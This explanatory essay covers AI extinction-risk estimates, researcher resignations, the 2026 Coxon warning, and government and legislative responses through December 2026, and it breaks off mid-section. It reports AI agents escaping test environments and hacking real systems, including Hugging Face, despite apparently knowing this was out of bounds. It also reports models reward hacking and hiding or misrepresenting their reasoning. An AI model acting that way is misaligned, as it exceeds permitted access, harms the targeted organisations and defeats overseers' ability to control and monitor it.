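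When Axios asked for his number two years later, Amodei said he hated the term p(doom), but he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly and a 75% chance of their going very well, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. These figures leave no room for any outcome in between, so he probably didn't choose them carefully. All three of his estimates are close together even though AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025. Either his beliefs barely changed or he had expected the improvement.

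Journalists have often treated Amodei's figure of 10% to 25% as a probability of extinction. Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then listed his figure next to Musk's 20%. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay that was again about a broader risk than extinction. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely.

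Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that asked AI labs to pause. The following March, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would end humanity. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well. Axios reported that he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

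Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" on Lex Fridman's podcast, but said he was optimistic. He argued that the higher the risk becomes, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. The two claims are consistent if he meant that the risk would be high without a response and low with one. He also assumed that people will notice the danger in time.

A month later, Hassabis told Fridman that he had no p(doom) figure; he had also declined to give one in 2024. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

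### The first staff to speak out

Employees had more to lose than their bosses by talking about the danger. Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The silence of former employees was therefore poor evidence that they were unworried.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned that May, as did the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He gave no probability. He continued working on advanced AI, moving to Anthropic the same month.

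In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. They called on companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

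One of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's shares.) Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Because "catastrophically harm" covers disasters that many people would survive, this is not the same as a 70% chance of extinction, though it is often repeated that way.

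Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, from armageddonprose, attributed his departure in its headline to an existential threat from AI. In the passage it quotes, however, Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* paired his resignation with that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week and compared its mistakes to Facebook's, but neither she nor Sharma gave odds of extinction.

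### Escaped agents and a letter about pace

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and broken into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations, according to a headline accompanying *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

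Nobody had asked the models to do this. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the agents were attempting the task they had been given, using skills their developers did not know they had. One of his readers was less reassured, and quoted investigators who found that the agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds. These incidents are direct evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, which until then had been mostly a prediction. They do not show that any AI wants to harm people.

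On July 28, after news of OpenAI's escape, employees of several rival companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, which Fortune (2026) described as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary".

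News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 names. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 five days later. On the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even with such senior people on the list, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

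Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, the letter gave no probability. It also did not mention extinction, which the 2023 statement had. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" toward AI that builds better AI, and said companies had to coordinate "to survive".

### The week of September 8, 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on Sunday, September 6, calling it risky to race toward AI that improves itself. He favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. The essay drew far less attention than a post by a 27-year-old researcher two days later.

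On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter said in an interview carried by TPT.

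Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood it, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private.

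Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Jacob was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account. Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not writing for the company, said AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

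Coxon said only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036. Marks included outcomes other than extinction and gave no number. Hubinger's claim was the clearest because it specified an event, a deadline and a minimum probability, without assuming that anything else would happen first.

The claim was also stronger than it seemed to people who remembered earlier figures. Nolan calls it close to the 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the survey question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent could have answered 10% while thinking extinction within a decade very unlikely. Even Hinton's 10% within 30 years amounts to only about 3.5% per decade if the risk is constant.

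Hubinger had written "I personally think", but the interview carried by TPT gave his estimate as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the estimate was personal and not a company forecast. Anthropic itself had not responded at that point.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on Wednesday of the same week. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case most people could die. As in 2023, he treated losing control and people dying as separate outcomes. But he gave no numbers this time, and his expectation applied only if alignment did not improve, so it does not show whether he had become more pessimistic.

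### Why this warning spread

Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of Coxon's post by September 10, roughly 25 times the 6.1 million that Leike's resignation post had drawn in 2024. Sharma's resignation post drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. One person can account for several views, so reports that Coxon's post reached over 100 million people overnight were probably too high.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers several explanations, including that the public was already angry at AI companies over data centers. Opinion had turned against new data centers in February and March, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. People who resented the industry had a reason to share a post that accused it of recklessness, even if they had never thought about extinction. This may explain part of the difference from 2024,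 but it explains Sharma's small audience less well, because he resigned just as opinion was turning.

Lichtenberg also notes that current employees confirmed what Coxon wrote. A reader can dismiss one person who has just quit as bitter or eccentric, but that is harder when the head of alignment science at the same company agrees and adds a number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Insiders were speaking to people who judged the number by ordinary standards. Axios observed that 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty in a laboratory, but nobody would board a plane whose maker gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

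Lichtenberg's third explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others encounter it more often. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade starts. A cascade works equally well for true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

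Leike's post was worded quite differently from Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls them nearly identical. Leike complained about priorities at one company, and Sharma wrote about a world with many crises. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within about four years and that its builders knew it. Coxon's claim is easier to understand and much more frightening, and it might have spread further than the other two in any year.

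Publicity helped too. Lambert says Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and suspects Coxon also told safety campaigners in advance so they could spread the news. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert considers the preparations ordinary media planning and thinks nobody involved expected such a response. With only one episode of this size, it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed.

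### The charge of marketing

Many people did not believe the researchers meant the odds they stated. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that AI companies have sometimes emphasized the danger of their technology, and that skeptics think they do this to make their products seem all-powerful. Others, including Andrew Ng in 2023, have suspected that the companies want regulation that would protect the largest of them. The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

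This theory doesn't fit Coxon well. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees receive their first shares after six, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI and would gain if investors became more excited about AI in general. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise its value.

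His finances are not evidence of the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. A better argument for their sincerity is that people in their field held these beliefs long before there was anything to sell. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. Shane Legg, for example, had warned of it by 2011.

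Coxon reported that companies sounded more alarmed in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were mainly advertising. Axios spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked and concerned". A company preparing to sell shares would also be unlikely to announce, as advertising, that it had no plan for controlling its future product.

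Amodei has answered the charge that such warnings are marketing with an example of what Anthropic gave up to be cautious. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the company had held back its first model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it was unsure whether the model was safe. The delay may have lost Anthropic the chance to release the first famous chatbot. Amodei has a stake in this account, but a delay that long would be a lot to give up for marketing.

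The accusation about regulation has more merit. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in several states, and in June 2026 he called for binding rules modeled on aircraft regulation, with technical tests for the most advanced models. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. One reader of a blog post about the episode thought this mattered little because the capital needed already keeps nearly everyone out. Another replied that a start-up can buy chips more easily than legal expertise.

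Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" to say that he thought only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry (Fortune, 2025). Whatever his motives, rules can benefit Anthropic and still be justified, just as an airline may profit from safety standards that its cheaper rivals cannot meet. The accusation that he wants to shut out competitors is a good reason to examine the details of a proposed law.

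Lambert makes a better objection, that the researchers are sincere but mistaken. He says that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. Many of them bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, so they also trust their prediction that AI will soon do AI research, with each generation building a better one faster than people can follow. Lambert expects much less from this process, because AI remains weak at intuition and creativity and people must still decide how to use limited computing power. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously.

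Lambert's account of why insiders might be overconfident is plausible, and Joseph Carlsmith said something similar about his own circle. It is less clear that Lambert's forecast deserves more trust than theirs, because he admits that the people he criticizes have predicted AI's progress better than he has.

### Why build it, then?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, took the researchers at their word and was furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that they were describing a weapon of mass destruction they might set off by accident, and had declared no interest in stopping.

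Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind of system. An AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. He argues that most agents are harmless. The hazardous ones have hacking tools, few safety checks and a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and they run for days without supervision. He proposes that companies stop developing these agents, and says they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

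The last claim is doubtful. Customers pay for agents that can work alone for a long time, so companies would lose a great deal by no longer offering them. The summer's break-ins also happened during tests of how well models could hack. Without such tests, developers would know less about what their models can do, though the tests needed better containment.

Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, so he does not share the belief that makes him angry. His moral objection, which does not depend on his technical views, is that someone who thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone needs a very good reason to work on it.

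The companies' main reason for going ahead is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI said it was going ahead because it expected AI to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be difficult and risky. Marks also mentioned commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

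This can be a sound argument, depending on what competition does to the risk. Suppose that a company puts the chance of extinction at 10% if it builds superintelligence first and at 20% if a careless rival does. If it stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20%. If it competes and has even odds of winning, the risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%,

so competing seems to be the responsible choice. But now suppose that the contest makes both companies hurry, which adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total becomes

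0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 26% = 21%,

and the careful company has made things worse by taking part.

Nobody knows how large that addition is, and every company that considers itself the careful one has a reason to assume it is small. Coxon thought it was large. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped his colleagues justify pressing on.

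If the companies continue only because their competitors would, they should welcome a rule that stops everyone. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to make such a rule work. Newport could fairly reply that its signatories carried on with their jobs after signing.

### After the companies' own alarm

Later in September, Hubinger quoted an essay by Amodei, writing that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic had sold its shares to the public by November 24, when Axios published Mills's report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). More than two dozen sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the more powerful models could be released safely.

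The sources described two technical problems. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

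Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern grows with seniority. Marks may have meant senior researchers while the employees meant managers, or the companies may differ. Either way, outsiders cannot infer what most employees believe from the ones who talk to reporters.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's first point is right, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

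On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They gave no probability of such disempowerment, which differs from the "lights out" that Altman had spoken of in 2023.

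They argued for shared rules, saying that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

They suggested measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

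Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

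## How governments and legislators responded, 2023 to 2026

Only governments can punish companies for exceeding a limit on superintelligence, and a limit has little force without punishment. AI companies began warning officials about human extinction in the spring of 2023. Many officials repeated the warning, and some drafted bills to prevent extinction. But the safety laws passed by December 2026 define catastrophe as something far smaller than extinction, and enforcing them doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely extinction is.

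### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. Blumenthal quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not yet said what it was. Altman replied that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world".

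Four months before he testified to Congress, Altman had spoken of "lights out for all of us", and two weeks after testifying he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. He is unlikely to have stopped worrying in between, so he probably chose milder words because he was speaking to Congress, though Blumenthal had also given him an easy way to avoid the subject. Altman asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one.

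Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more direct, reading out the statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. In the same speech, she proposed an international panel of experts like the one that advises governments on climate change and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators can estimate that number fairly well, but they cannot do the same for a probability of extinction.

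In October 2023 the British Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. To pose such a threat, an AI system would need control over something powerful, such as weapons or the financial system, and would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

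The phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" is hardly more informative than "non-zero", because it is difficult to imagine what evidence could rule out a danger from machines that nobody has built. But it gave the government a reason to study the danger without taking a side. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and told the public that losing control of AI was not something to lose sleep over "right now".

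A week later, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stated that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI but not extinction. As with the researchers' statement in May, the signatories could agree because the text left out the points they disagreed on.

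On December 6, 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a private forum on "doomsday scenarios" and asked participants for their p(doom). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng attended, so the answers probably varied widely. The AI policy plan that the senators published in May 2024 contained no probability. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense.

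Lina Khan, unusually for a senior official, gave a figure for the probability of human extinction, 15%, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. The commission was then investigating whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data and harmed people by generating false statements about them. Congress had given the commission power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it would probably have acted in much the same way whatever figure she had given.

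### The turn away from "safety"

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The dangers listed in the order included a model evading human control through deception. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a four-person company, $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's March 2024 report warned that, in the worst case, AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It recommended making it illegal to train models above a certain size without permission. The State Department said the report did not represent the government's views.

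CNN reported that Gladstone had also asked people at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone cautioned that they were informal and probably biased. Nothing of the kind happened that year, but this is weak evidence against even the highest answer. Someone who began the year thinking 4% and 20% equally likely to be the right figure should have ended it with a probability of

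0.80 / (0.80 + 0.96) = 45%

that the right figure had been 20%, down from 50%.

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt to pass a law about AI catastrophes. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from an AI-designed weapon, and to be able to shut their models down. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, while Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The scientists' positions on the bill matched their opinions about existential risk almost exactly.

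Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection, which had little to do with extinction, was that the bill judged a model by its size and cost and ignored whether people used it for anything dangerous. He argued that this might give the public "a false sense of security". A small specialized model can be harmful, but regulating by use would do nothing about a model that causes harm before anyone uses it.

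In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said at the Paris summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit, that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

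The speech shows that the language used in 2023 to discuss AI risk had become politically unwelcome in Washington, but it is less clear what Vance believed about the danger. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about pausing because China might not pause too. People who think superintelligence could be disastrous often make the same argument.

### The scientific reports give no number

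The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific assessment, which Bengio chaired. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, had advisers nominated by 30 countries. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, existing systems could not cause this, and expert opinion on its likelihood over the next several years "varies greatly". Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but worth attention because the harm could be severe.

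The second edition, in February 2026, still gave no probability and described experts as divided. But it included new evidence that models had become better at working alone and more often distinguished tests from real use, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring.

Bengio had publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20% in 2023, but he could hardly have put his own guess into a document meant to represent scientists from so many countries. Without any numbers, though, one reader may take a "modest" likelihood to mean 1% and another 15%. Every contributor could have been asked for an anonymous estimate and the full range printed, which would have measured the disagreement without endorsing any figure.

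### Catastrophe as 50 deaths

Legislators cannot be quite so vague, because companies and courts need to know what a law covers. Their solution has been to define a catastrophe by deaths and damage, at a level that makes the dispute over extinction irrelevant:

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Passed, then vetoed |
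| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Signed with amendments, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | 50 deaths | $1 billion | A company's proposal |

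The last row comes from *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought New York's law closer to California's.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law's threshold is far below extinction, but these are also the main ways in which people fear AI could cause it.

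The low threshold makes agreement easier. In 2022, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction differed about eightfold. In 2026, similar groups put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62% and 70%. A legislator can listen to either group and conclude that a law should address such an event.

But a single threshold gives companies no reason to worry more about larger disasters. Suppose that one model has a 1% chance of killing 100 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected numbers of deaths are

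0.01 × 100 = 1 and 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

The second model is far worse by this measure, but a court might decide that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to be "material", in which case SB 53 would cover only the first.

SB 53 also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while some investors thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion in September 2026. Governments had taken a similar approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for "intolerable" risk.

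Even these modest state laws had powerful opponents. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the measure. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Congress after September 8, 2026

Senator Cruz called the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger "scary as hell". On the talk show *The View*, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). His support matters more than most senators' because he chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI safety researchers.

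Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). But Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a select committee. Ted Lieu of California promoted an existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to turn off any AI system. A switch would help with a system that its developers still control, but not necessarily with one that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

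One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," about Coxon, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Rob Bensinger had suspected in 2021 that safety researchers kept their highest estimates private for this reason. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI.

House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a data center bill. By mid-September the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman in 2023, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender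 (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Trump was the larger obstacle to regulation. On September 10, 2026, he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. He worried that the United States would be in a very bad position if it lost the AI race, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic研究员警告"AI灭绝人类"后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described him as opposed to regulation.

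The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was openly dismissive at a defense conference on the same day as Trump's remark. He spoke of a "doom loop" and said that fear of data centers and "fear of change" had come together in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and the government could deal with the possible harms, as Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports.

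Michael may have been partly right about why the post spread, since the public had already turned against data centers. But that has no bearing on whether Hubinger's estimate was too high, and Michael gave no estimate of his own. He was also in a dispute with Anthropic, having helped lead negotiations over military use of its models. When the company insisted on extra safeguards, the Pentagon declared it a threat to the supply chain, a designation Anthropic was challenging in court.

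Other Republicans suspected a financial motive. They scoffed at the warnings as a "blatant money grab", according to the headline of Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). In October, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares (Stan, *'Panic-inducing'*, 2026).

### Sanders's ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed the most drastic response in Congress. He first arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so the senators would hear about an actual incident as well as what might happen in the future.

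A week later Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules were in place, according to the Associated Press's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

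Whether this is a good idea depends much more on the disputed probability than SB 53 does. With extinction valued at $8,000 trillion, a fully effective worldwide ban costing $100 trillion was worthwhile at a risk above 1.25%. Now suppose that a ban in the United States alone would cost half as much but remove only a quarter of the risk, because developers elsewhere would carry on. The break-even probability doubles:

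$50 trillion / (0.25 × $8,000 trillion) = 2.5%.

The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose median probability of extinction was 3%, would still narrowly support the ban. They would oppose one that removed only a fifth of the risk at the same cost, because it would be justified only if the probability were above 3.1%. Other countries' behavior therefore matters about as much as the probability, which is a strong argument for a treaty.

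### Calls for a treaty in Britain

British politicians have even more reason to want one. Most of the companies that build the best models are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not most of its rivals.

On September 8, the day of Coxon's post, Labour member of Parliament (MP) Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they also wanted him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

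Sobel had used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP propose a new law in a short speech. Few bills introduced this way pass without the government's help. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the next stage, for November 13. But *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on November 19 as the first on the subject in the House of Commons chamber, so MPs had apparently not debated Sobel's bill on November 13. Lake, a Welsh MP, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and cited a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. Debates of this kind do not bind the government.

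Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter, asked the government what it was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. In its answer, published on September 28 in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government acknowledged "serious risks" but did not mention superintelligence. It said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Oversight at that stage is sensible for a medical chatbot, but the company that owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face was still testing them.

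In October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of four AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published the first report from its AI inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18. It found that Britain had no legal power to examine a model before release, to make companies report incidents or to halt a dangerous system. The AI Security Institute depended on companies' goodwill for all three.

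The committee's list of ten gaps began with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wrote that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. This is a reasonable complaint about the Seoul approach, which left the thresholds to companies. But a government that sets a threshold for extinction risk will need a way to tell whether a model exceeds it. An October briefing for MPs, Rough's *AI safety* (2026), notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

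The committee called for an international convention on AI safety and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. Burnham had already described Britain as "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation, though his government had not agreed on how far its own rules should go, according to an October report, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

### Bills on the table in December

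By early December, legislators in Washington had moved from statements to detailed proposals, but none of these had become law:

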